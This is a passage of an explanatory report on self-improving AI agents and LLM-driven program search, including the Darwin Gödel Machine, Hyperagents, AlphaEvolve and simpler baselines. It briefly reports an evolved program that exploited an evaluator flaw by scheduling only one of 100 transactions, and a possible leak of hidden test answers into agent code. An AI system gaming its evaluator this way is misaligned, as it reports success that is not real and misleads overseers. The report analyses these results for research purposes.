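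He expected an AI to gain even more from foresight, because it could improve the reasoning behind its designs. Suppose it invents a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it uses such a method itself, it can switch to the new one and have a better memory for its next problem.

The contrast with evolution is probably too sharp in one respect. Past selection shapes which variants turn up later, as in Watson's computer models, so evolution can get better at solving new problems without looking ahead. But this still takes many generations of exposure to similar problems.

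The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for, objected that this gives too much credit to brilliant design. In his view, most economic progress comes from many small innovations, usually tied to particular kinds of work, which people find in practice, try out and copy from one another. Deep insights that improve everything at once are rare. He therefore thought a single AI, however clever, would find it hard to outpace an economy of people and machines that share their discoveries.

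Hanson's reply supports trials more than it supports evolution. Small innovations can be well informed, and a firm that tests one change at a time can accumulate them without a population of rival firms. Yudkowsky's designer could run tests too. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much a very intelligent system could predict before trying anything, and how widely each of its improvements would help.

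Present AI systems fit neither picture well. Yudkowsky imagined an AI reading its own source code and rewriting the weak parts, but a large model consists of billions of weights that nobody can read like code. The harness around the model is ordinary software, so foresight is more useful there. Favaro and Clark's description of AI research as a long series of small fixes seems closer to Hanson's picture. But Claude accumulated its 52-fold speed-up of training code without a whole economy to learn from, though it had a fixed goal and quick feedback, which much of AI research lacks.

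### Where gradients stop

A gradient is available only if small adjustments are possible and their effects change smoothly. A network's weight can go from 0.30 to 0.31, but its number of layers must be whole, and a program with only half of a change made usually won't run. Choosing to spend a month on better data instead of a better memory has no gradient either.

Researchers can sometimes get around this. DARTS, a method that Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang introduced in 2018, runs several possible network components at once, uses gradients to adjust how much each contributes, and then keeps the strongest ones. It doesn't have to train a separate network for each combination, but it can choose only among components that somebody has listed.

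Even weights can be awkward to train by gradient if the goal is hard to express as an error on individual examples. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model so that its direct answers match its separate statements about what it knows. The score depends on how the two outputs relate, so the training uses an evolution strategy. For code and most research decisions, a system has to propose a change and then test whether it works. It can still avoid many of the tests that take the most time or compute if it can predict their results from smaller ones.

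AI developers do this with scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's error and the amount of computing used to train it. Suppose training runs that use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing end with errors of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 above the lowest possible level. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts this excess error by a fifth. If the pattern continues, a run with 10,000 units should end with an excess error of about 0.41. The three small runs together use 111 units, about 1 percent of what the large run would use.

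OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, but said some other abilities remained hard to forecast. A low error in predicting text doesn't show exactly what a model will be able to do.

A scaling law can also be wrong in ways that only more trials reveal. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computing should use most of it for larger models and comparatively little for more text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. They then used the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, to train a model with 70 billion weights that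 outperformed it. Developers had been making their models too big, partly because they had trusted the 2020 extrapolation.

Prediction reduces the number of trials needed but doesn't eliminate them, and it works best for designs that resemble ones already tested. A new architecture may follow a different scaling curve, which a system can discover only by training a few small versions. The curves of two designs can also cross, so that one performs better in small models and the other in large ones. A system that drops every design that does worse in small tests will then discard the one that would have been better at full size.

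## The case for keeping many variants rather than the best one

A system risks dropping a good design too early whenever it judges each change by its immediate effect on the score, not just in small training runs. Several groups that build self-improving agents conclude that a system should keep its weaker versions as well as its best one.

The argument for keeping many variants extends the earlier example of two switches that raise the score only if both are flipped. Some large gains depend on a change that lowers the score at first, and a search that keeps only its best version rejects that change. To keep improving, the search therefore needs an archive of past variants, including weaker ones, any of which may become a parent later.

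If the argument is right, population search has an advantage over single-line selection, and may even be necessary. That depends on how often useful changes do harm at first, and on whether keeping an archive is the only way to reach the gains they eventually lead to.

### Two changes that help only together

Suppose an agent scores 60 on a coding test. One possible change makes it attempt every task several times, and another makes it compare its attempts and submit the best. Either change alone lowers the score to 55, because extra attempts waste time without a good way to choose between them, and comparing wastes time when there is only one attempt. With both changes the agent scores 80. Each change appears in one proposal out of 20, independently of the other.

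A search that keeps only the best version rejects either change on its own, so it needs a proposal that contains both. The chance of that is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400, so it takes about 400 trials on average. A search with an archive can keep whichever change turns up first, which takes about 10 trials. If it then uses that variant as the parent a third of the time, the chance that a trial adds the missing change is 1/3 × 1/20, or 1 in 60, so the search reaches 80 after about 70 trials in total.

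This saving depends on how the search chooses parents. If it used the weaker variant as a parent only once in 20 trials, finding the missing change would take about 400 trials, and the archive would be no better than waiting for both changes at once. A long search would help by producing several such variants. But an archive also fills up with variants that lead nowhere, and these may score the same as a variant with half of a good idea.

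A designer who saw that the two changes belong together would propose both at once and need only one trial. Even with unreliable foresight, if half the proposals with one change also included the other, both would appear together about once in 40 trials, which is sooner than with the archive. A single-line search can also succeed by accepting a temporary loss. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, sometimes accepts a worse version, but less often as the search goes on. The two-change example is a good reason to allow steps that bring no improvement, but keeping an archive is only one way to do that.

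### Novelty and open-endedness

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed in 2011 that selecting for the best score can fail badly. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze and scored each one by how close the robot finished to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends came close to the exit, while the real route led away from it at first. Selection by score solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley then ignored the exit, compared each robot's finishing point with an archive of earlier ones, and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. This method, called novelty search, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. Once robots had reached all the easy places, later robots could finish somewhere new only by getting further through the maze.

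Novelty search could find the maze's exit because the walls limited the number of ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that a robot could wander off indefinitely, novelty search rarely found the exit. Computer programs are more like the open maze, since there are endless ways to write a new program that does nothing useful. Novelty alone is therefore a poor guide for an agent that rewrites its own code. The agent also needs a score, or some judgement about which differences are interesting.

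In a 2024 position paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a superhuman system has to keep making discoveries that are new to people but that people can still learn from. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. A stream of random numbers isn't open-ended, because there is nothing in it to learn, and neither is a program that soon repeats itself.

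This claim of necessity concerns what a system produces, not how it searches. A lone mathematician who kept proving surprising theorems would be open-ended under this definition without keeping a population. An argument for archives also requires the claim that lasting novelty depends on them, which experiments can test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a coding agent edits its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting agents. The archive starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the code around it changes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents' code, and either it or OpenAI's o3-mini worked on the test tasks.

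Each round begins with the choice of a parent. Every agent in the archive that has not yet solved all its tasks gets a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine children its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as for a childless agent that solved only 20 percent. The rule can even favour a child that did worse than its parent. If the parent scored 45 percent and its only child 40, the child's weight is 0.27 and the parent's is 0.19.

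Zhang and colleagues call the second part of the formula a novelty bonus. It depends on how little the search has used an agent, whereas Lehman and Stanley's reward depends on whether the agent does something new.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then describes one general improvement as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The variation is therefore informed, partly by a model outside the agent. That model also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, so answers could have leaked into the new code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

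The new agent is then tested in stages, because full tests are expensive. It first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code, and gets 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, an agent that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two gets another 140. An agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench, about half of the new agents could still edit code.

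The system ran for 80 rounds, with one new agent in each. Its best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. A leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0 percent on the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gain was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, so about three tenths of that gain did not carry over to the full benchmark.

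A programmer might have thought of many of the improvements. The agent learned to view and change part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to try again if it had changed only the tests. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them, so the population search had produced an agent that itself used generate and test.

Some improvements seem to depend on the model an agent runs on. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent and the original agent scored 19.0 percent. On the same model, the best Polyglot agent scored only 36.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the original.

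The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence for keeping weaker variants. It is consistent with their argument, but the search might have reached an equally good agent by another route, and the lower scores may have been partly bad luck. An agent with a 40 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks solves 24 on average, but it often solves four more or four fewer. Four tasks are more than 6 percentage points, which is larger than the loss in the example of two changes. Keeping an archive can prevent an agent from being discarded because of bad luck, but testing the agent again can also do this.

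### Latest version, best version or archive

Zhang and colleagues tested what the archive contributed by running the system with one part changed at a time. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, and the Polyglot scores are for the 50 tasks used in the search.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No archive, always edits its latest version | 23.0 | 14.0 |
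| Always edits its best version | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive, but the original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |

The paper mainly compares the full system with one that always edits its most recent version. The difference is huge, but it is weak evidence on whether to keep many variants or only the best one, because the system without an archive doesn't keep the best one. It accepts every change that leaves it able to edit code, however much worse the change makes it. It has no earlier version to fall back on, so a bad edit makes every later edit harder. A system that kept only its best version would have rejected the bad edit.

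The more useful comparison, in an appendix, is with a version that always edits the best agent found so far. On SWE-bench, this version closes 16.7 points of the 27-point gap between the system without an archive and the full system, leaving 10.3. On Polyglot, it closes 16 of 24 points, leaving 8, or four tasks out of 50. Most of the archive's apparent benefit therefore comes from not building on bad versions.

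The remaining difference is probably not all due to chance. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average score of 40.7 percent and a standard deviation of 2.3, so 30.0 would be a surprisingly low result for it. But they report no repeat runs for the version that edits only its best agent, or for any version on SWE-bench. The versions also used different resources for the same number of rounds. A SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive, or with the original agent making every edit, cost about $10,000.

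Another test found a smaller advantage. Wang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with SICA, the system from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). SICA stores its past agents but always has the best one edit itself. Both systems started from the same agent and could use up to 800 task evaluations. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent and SICA 50.0, a difference of two tasks, even though repeated errors stopped SICA from improving after 360 evaluations. On Polyglot, they reached 27.1 and 25.4 percent respectively, a difference of about one task.

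These results suggest that keeping an archive of possible parents gives coding agents some advantage over keeping only the best version, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain. They provide no evidence that an archive is necessary, because the systems that built only on their best version also improved a good deal. On SWE-bench, a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that worked this way nearly doubled its starting score.

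### Making the editor editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that reads logs and requests an improvement is fixed and written specifically for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this step part of the program that the system can change. A hyperagent has one part that does tasks and another that edits agents, and the editing part can rewrite itself. The system keeps the archive and a similar rule for choosing parents.

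The change matters most for tasks unlike coding. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing itself, but an agent that gets better at poetry probably won't. The experiments therefore included predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores over five runs, on tasks held back from the search:

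| Version of the system | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| No archive, always edits its latest version | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Archive, but with a fixed editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the archive and the editable editor are necessary for sustained improvement. Five runs are better evidence than one, but the version without an archive has the same problem as before, because it builds on its latest agent even if that agent is worse than the one it replaced. A search that kept its best agent could at least have preserved any useful change it found.

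The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, although the model behind it could probably have judged some papers correctly. A median of zero over five runs means that at least three runs ended with a score of zero. The 95 percent interval for the version without an archive extends to 0.560, so some runs did much better. The archive may have helped partly by making a whole run less likely to fail for a reason as simple as formatting.

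The experiments give clearer evidence that the editor itself improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had worked on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the editors, which could then change the graders but not themselves. After 50 rounds, the experienced editors had produced graders with a median score of 0.630, while the original editor's graders scored 0.0. Moving only the experienced editor gave 0.620, and moving only the part that did the tasks gave 0.100.

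This is recursive self-improvement in a limited sense, because earlier changes made the system better at producing later ones. But when the whole system could keep changing for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience helped the system early on but did not clearly improve its final score. Zhang and colleagues also say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

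Some of the experienced editors had built themselves a memory of past attempts. In one run, according to the notes, the 55th agent was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, while the 64th was slightly less accurate but better balanced, and the editor planned to combine their strengths. When a later agent accepted 94 percent of papers, the editor traced this to an overcorrection and tried to reverse it. This looks more like engineering than blind mutation. A system that can work out which changes belong together may also need fewer of the weak intermediate versions that an archive is supposed to preserve.

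### Judging an agent by its descendants

If scores can mislead, it may help to choose parents by how their descendants perform. Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine does this by counting the tests that an agent and all its descendants have passed and failed. Together, these agents form a clade, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for a group with a common ancestor.

Suppose agent A passed 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants passed 18 of 30, while agent B passed 6 of 10 and its descendants passed 12 of 30. A search that ranks agents only by their own scores would favor B, 60 percent to 40. But A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, passed 22 of 40 tasks, or 55 percent, while B's passed 18 of 40, or 45 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore be more likely to select A. Its selection is still partly random, so agents with few results can also be selected.

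At each step it also either edits an agent or tests one on a single task, so it doesn't have to test a new agent on a whole batch of tasks straight away. An agent that fails its first few tasks therefore uses fewer tests than it would in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The search makes new agents more slowly as it goes on, with about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's criterion for choosing parents predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, which rely on an agent's own results, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect prediction. Squaring these shows that current scores accounted for only 8 to 20 percent of the variation in the descendants' best scores. The clade method's correlations, weighted toward estimates based on more tests, were 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63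 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left out the branch that contained the best descendant.

This is better evidence that scores mislead than two dips in one family tree, but better predictions produced only slightly better agents. After 800 evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 30.5 percent on Polyglot. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 53.3 and 27.1 percent, a difference of about two tasks on each. The saving in processor time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours instead of 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot, though much of this saving may come from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

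In a longer run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent's score also rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent on related tasks it had not seen, so most of the gain was not specific to the tasks used in the search.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting their method to the original Gödel machine, which accepts only changes it can prove worthwhile. A system that knew the true potential of every agent, meaning how good the best agent in its clade is expected to become, could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that the system can repeat tests under the same conditions, that proofs use no resources, and that every edit uses the same amount.

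The ideal system in this theorem doesn't need a population. It considers one parent and one child, and accepts or rejects the child. If it can predict that a weaker child will lead to better descendants, it can accept the child and discard the parent. A real system keeps several lines going because it can't predict which will do well. An archive is therefore partly a substitute for prediction, and it should become less valuable as a system gets better at predicting what its changes will lead to.

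Researchers have also since tried to choose parents more accurately. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a method in which a judge compares agents in pairs instead of giving each one a score. The system ranks the agents using all the comparisons so far and chooses parents from that ranking. The same paper describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which adds a reviewer that evolves with the coding agent and gives feedback before the full test.

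### Using the archive as evidence

An archive can also help a system decide what to change. In the Darwin and Huxley machines, each edit usually responds to one agent's failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's method of choosing parents but often gives the editor two records to compare. Sometimes the records show one agent on two tasks, which may reveal a weakness that affects both. Other times they show agents from different branches on the same task. If one solved it, the editor looks for the reason and adapts the idea to the agent that failed, without copying code between them.

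Comparisons can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a failed task depends on ten features of an agent's code, only one of which is faulty. An editor that knows nothing else has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right one. If the agent also fails a task that depends on only three of those features, and the same fault explains both failures, the chance rises to 1 in 3. A successful agent can also help by showing which features are probably not to blame.

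Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons improve the chance of a successful repair under a simple model. In their simulation of the search, the advantage disappeared when comparisons made repairs no more likely to succeed. But they chose how much comparisons improved repairs in the simulation, so only experiments with real agents can show how much comparisons help.

In those experiments, the Huxley and Mendel machines started from the same agent and used the same open model, Qwen3.6, with the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3 percent. The Huxley machine raised this to 73.3 percent and the Mendel machine to 78.3 percent. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8 percent, which the Huxley machine raised to 77.9 percent and the Mendel machine to 93.2 percent. The starting score on SWE-bench was well above the 50.0 percent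 that the Darwin machine reached after 80 rounds. The sets of tasks differ, but newer models have probably raised scores at least as much as the Darwin machine's whole search did.

The Mendel machine's improvements also carried over better to new tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that neither machine had used in its search, the starting agent scored 16.7 percent, the best agent from the Huxley machine's Polyglot run scored 13.3 percent, and the Mendel machine's scored 26.7 percent.

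On Polyglot, the final score was 79.7 percent when only comparisons between tasks were removed and 74.6 percent when only comparisons between agents were removed. The Huxley machine, which uses neither, had reached 77.9 percent. Either kind alone therefore changed the score by only one or two tasks, while both together added about nine. The two kinds may help only in combination, but the result could also be largely luck, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

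The main experiments compare two systems that both keep an archive, so they don't measure the value of having one. They do suggest that old variants can be useful even if nobody builds on them again. A single-line search could store the logs of its rejected versions and learn from them while always editing the best version. SICA already does something like this, because its editor looks through the archive for ideas. A fair test of branching from many parents would give both kinds of search the same records and budget, then check whether going back to weaker versions still helps.

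## Whether populations improve program search by language models

In program search, a language model writes programs for a fixed task and a scorer runs them, while the model stays the same. Most such searches therefore aren't self-improvement, although some of the programs they produce help train the next model. Testing a program often takes far less computing than testing a whole agent, so it should be easier to find out whether a population helps when programs evolve than when agents do.

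### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Its user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate and returns a score. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
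2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
3. A language model writes an edit, specifying which lines to replace and what to put there.
4. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator scores the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

Two versions of Gemini write the edits, a faster one that supplies many ideas and a stronger one that supplies fewer but better ones. To save computation, a new program can start with easy tests and move on to harder ones only if it does well.

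The database borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each kind, so a short, slow program can survive beside a long, fast one. The other method divides the population into islands, which *EvoMaestro* (2026) defines as sub-populations that evolve independently. A strong program on one island can't immediately crowd out the programs on the others.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper about the system, describes the system's loop as mimicking natural selection. Of the four levels, the loop belongs to population search because a person writes the score. Its variation is informed.

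Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own AI infrastructure. One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go unused. Another sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent and cut total training time by 1 percent. Engineers used to spend months on this kind of tuning, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. It also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, by 32 percent. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit for Google's AI chips, though other design software caught them independently.

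Gemini writes the edits, so the shorter training run is a small example of a model improving the process that produces its successors. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of improvement takes months. A 1 percent reduction in training time doesn't show that the next Gemini will be better at finding further reductions.

### What the test without evolution compared

These successes don't show how much the population contributed. Novikov and colleagues tested this by switching off parts of the system on two problems. One was to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time, did clearly worse on both problems over three runs with the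 same computing budget.

This test compares population search with generate and test, but not with single-line selection, which keeps only one current program. One of AlphaEvolve's matrix programs took 15 successive changes to reach. A model that always starts from the original would have to write all 15 at once, but single-line selection could have collected them one by one, as long as none of them lowered the score. The test is therefore good evidence that inheritance helped on these problems, but little evidence about whether keeping many versions did.

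Many other comparisons also lack a search without a population on the same budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a system that beat two others on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets, but all three keep populations. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve recommendation and ranking software, which found that none of the developers had run a random search with the same budget.

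### Two baselines that ignore the score when choosing parents

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compared population-based search with two much simpler methods. The first, independent sampling, gives the model the same problem up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.

The second method, sequential sampling, starts with 20 programs and runs them. For each new program, it picks three at random from those that ran without errors and shows them to the model with their results. Each run lasts ten rounds of 20 programs, and the method does up to six runs, each from scratch, for a total of up to 1,200 programs. Neither method chooses parents by score, although in sequential sampling the model can use the results to build on the best of the three.

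The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI designed to find good programs in few attempts. It has islands and an archive, uses complex rules for choosing parents, and rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones. The comparison doesn't look biased against ShinkaEvolve, since Risi works at Sakana AI, one of the system's developers helped with the runs, and Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of its settings because it wasn't competitive under the defaults.

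Each method could spend $20 on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts.

| Method | Matches or beats ShinkaEvolve | Matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published result | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent sampling | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2.3 |
| Sequential sampling | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 |
| ShinkaEvolve | – | 3 of 9 | 1.9 |

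All three methods tied on two problems. Of the rest, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling beat it on two and lost on five, so "competitive" describes sequential sampling better than independent sampling. Sequential sampling also beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two, which again suggests that building on earlier programs helps.

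In machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions, on 6 of 10 tasks, while independent sampling beat it on only 2. On ten difficult optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method, both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on 8. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have narrowed its search too early to a poor line of programs, or wasted attempts on small edits when a full rewrite would have worked better.

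These results have limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 per problem. They couldn't rerun AlphaEvolve, which is not public and probably used a much larger budget. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had fitted 593 spheres around a central one, compared with 402 for ShinkaEvolve and 438 for both baselines. On some problems, differences between good methods may appear only after a long search.

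Gideoni and colleagues expect the simple methods to still perform well with larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems.

A larger study shows that single runs can mislead. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three population systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On a task that involved planning cheap data transfers between computing clouds, EvoX had the worst expected score of the three from a single run, but the best when researchers kept the best of 40 runs. Extra rounds sometimes added nothing. On a scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with 38 runs of only 40 rounds each.

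Running a population search many times and keeping the best result is generate and test, with whole populations as the candidates. Fresh starts would matter less if a single population reliably escaped dead ends.

Repeating the search also produced more ways to exploit the evaluator. On the scheduling task, AdaEvolve's best program scored over four times any earlier result by scheduling only one of 100 transactions, because the evaluator didn't check that every transaction was scheduled. Two of the 40 runs found this flaw, so a comparison based on one run would probably have missed it.

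### Hints, problem statements and lucky scores

How people set up a search can matter more than how the search chooses parents. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. Its standard prompt includes the best known result and hints such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found the best packing in 3 of 3 runs with this prompt, but in only 1 of 3 with a plain one.

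This is a very small test. If the hints had no effect and four of the six runs would have succeeded anyway, all three runs with hints would be among those four about one time in five. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, so giving every method the same hints may still favour one of them.

Changing the problem itself had a clearer effect. One problem is to choose the coefficients of a function so that a certain number is as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that for $20. After Gideoni and colleagues allowed functions with more terms and rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

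The tie doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, since unequal methods can tie on an easy problem. But the large improvement came from a person who changed what the programs were allowed to search for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) likewise describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve well. A system that improved itself without people would also need to do this work, which neither an archive nor a single incumbent does automatically.

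Noisy scores caused a different problem when the programs were designs for AI agents. Each design made up to ten calls to a small language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS each wrote dozens of designs and kept the one with the best score. Gideoni and colleagues found that the chosen designs scored more than 10 percentage points lower on new questions. A hand-written design that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer dropped only about 5 points and did better than all of them.

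Luck alone could produce a drop of this size. If 50 designs each have a 30 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and each answers 90 questions, the luckiest will typically score about 41 percent and then fall back to about 30 percent on the next test. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen designs ten times instead of three, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. Retesting the most promising designs before choosing one helped independent sampling find a design that performed about as well as taking the most common of ten answers. An archive can hide the mistake of choosing a lucky design, because that design may have many descendants.

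### One line of descent

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that keeps only the best version of the code found so far. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, which reproduces Karpathy's announcement, describes how it works. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks its error on text not used in training. The agent keeps the change if the error falls and discards it otherwise. A person writes the agent's instructions but doesn't touch the code. One graphics processor can run about 100 experiments overnight.

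In about two days, according to Verdent, the agent ran 700 experiments and kept 20 improvements. Together, these cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by about 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. At twelve an hour, the agent could have run only 576 experiments in two days, so these secondhand figures may be inexact, or the long run may have used a different setup. VibeCodeHQ reports that all the improvements also worked in a model with twice as many layers, so they were probably not just due to chance.

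This is a clear case of steady improvement without a population. It isn't recursive self-improvement, because the agent worked on another model's training code and did not get better at research. It also can't show what an archive would have added, because nobody knows how many useful combinations the loop missed.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compares a similar method with independent attempts. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edited versions of the best program so far, and the best new version replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The method has no archive and never combines two programs.

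With the same number of attempts, it did better on circle packing than a search that always edited the original program. It also did best on a second problem, but the differences on a third were not significant. Beck and colleagues also tried adding ways to preserve variety and combine solutions, and concluded that none were necessary. They ran each method only three times per problem and used a different model for each problem, so the results may not carry over to other combinations of model and problem.

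Their best circle packing had a sum of radii of 2.635983085, which beat AlphaEvolve's 2.635863 and improved on the previous published record in the eighth decimal place. They also beat AlphaEvolve on the second problem, but not the best known result. On the third they reached 1.1095, well below AlphaEvolve's 1.1584 and below the 1.1237 that Gideoni and colleagues had reached by independent sampling with a different model.

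Beck and colleagues also tried to improve the language model during the search by applying evolution strategies to its weights. On circle packing, this raised the average score of the model's programs but lowered the best score. Random changes to the weights without learning gave a higher best score, and repeated attempts by the unchanged model gave a higher one still. Someone looking for a record needs only one excellent program, so a method that makes the model more dependable can make the search worse.

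The methods differ mainly in what the model gets to build on:

| Method | What a new program builds on | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent sampling; AlphaEvolve without evolution | The original problem or program | Generate and test |
| Karpathy's loop; Hill Sampling | The best version so far | Single-line selection |
| Sequential sampling | Three random programs that ran | Between levels: inheritance from several parents, but no choice of parents by score |
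| AlphaEvolve; ShinkaEvolve | Stored programs, chosen partly by score | Population search |

The methods in the middle two rows made progress without a population whose parents were chosen by score, which counts against the claim that program search needs one. These results don't count against Campbell's weaker claim that new knowledge needs trials, because every method generated many programs, tested them, and discarded most.

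### Where a population may still help

Some evidence suggests that populations are more useful on harder problems. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) describes tests on bin packing, where a program has to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. On easy versions, evolving programs had no advantage over writing new ones independently. On harder versions, keeping a population outside the model and combining programs from it helped, but showing the model a parent and asking for a better version gave no significant advantage. These results fit the argument for archives, though the test used only three kinds of problem and three runs of each.

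*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports a larger effect in machine learning tasks. With the same language model, the system went from matching the best known result on 20 percent of scientific tasks to matching it on 50 percent after a change to a harness based on evolutionary search. That harness also has a memory of past experience and instructions for fixing, improving and combining programs. A single-line search could also use the memory and most of those instructions, so the population may account for only part of the gain.

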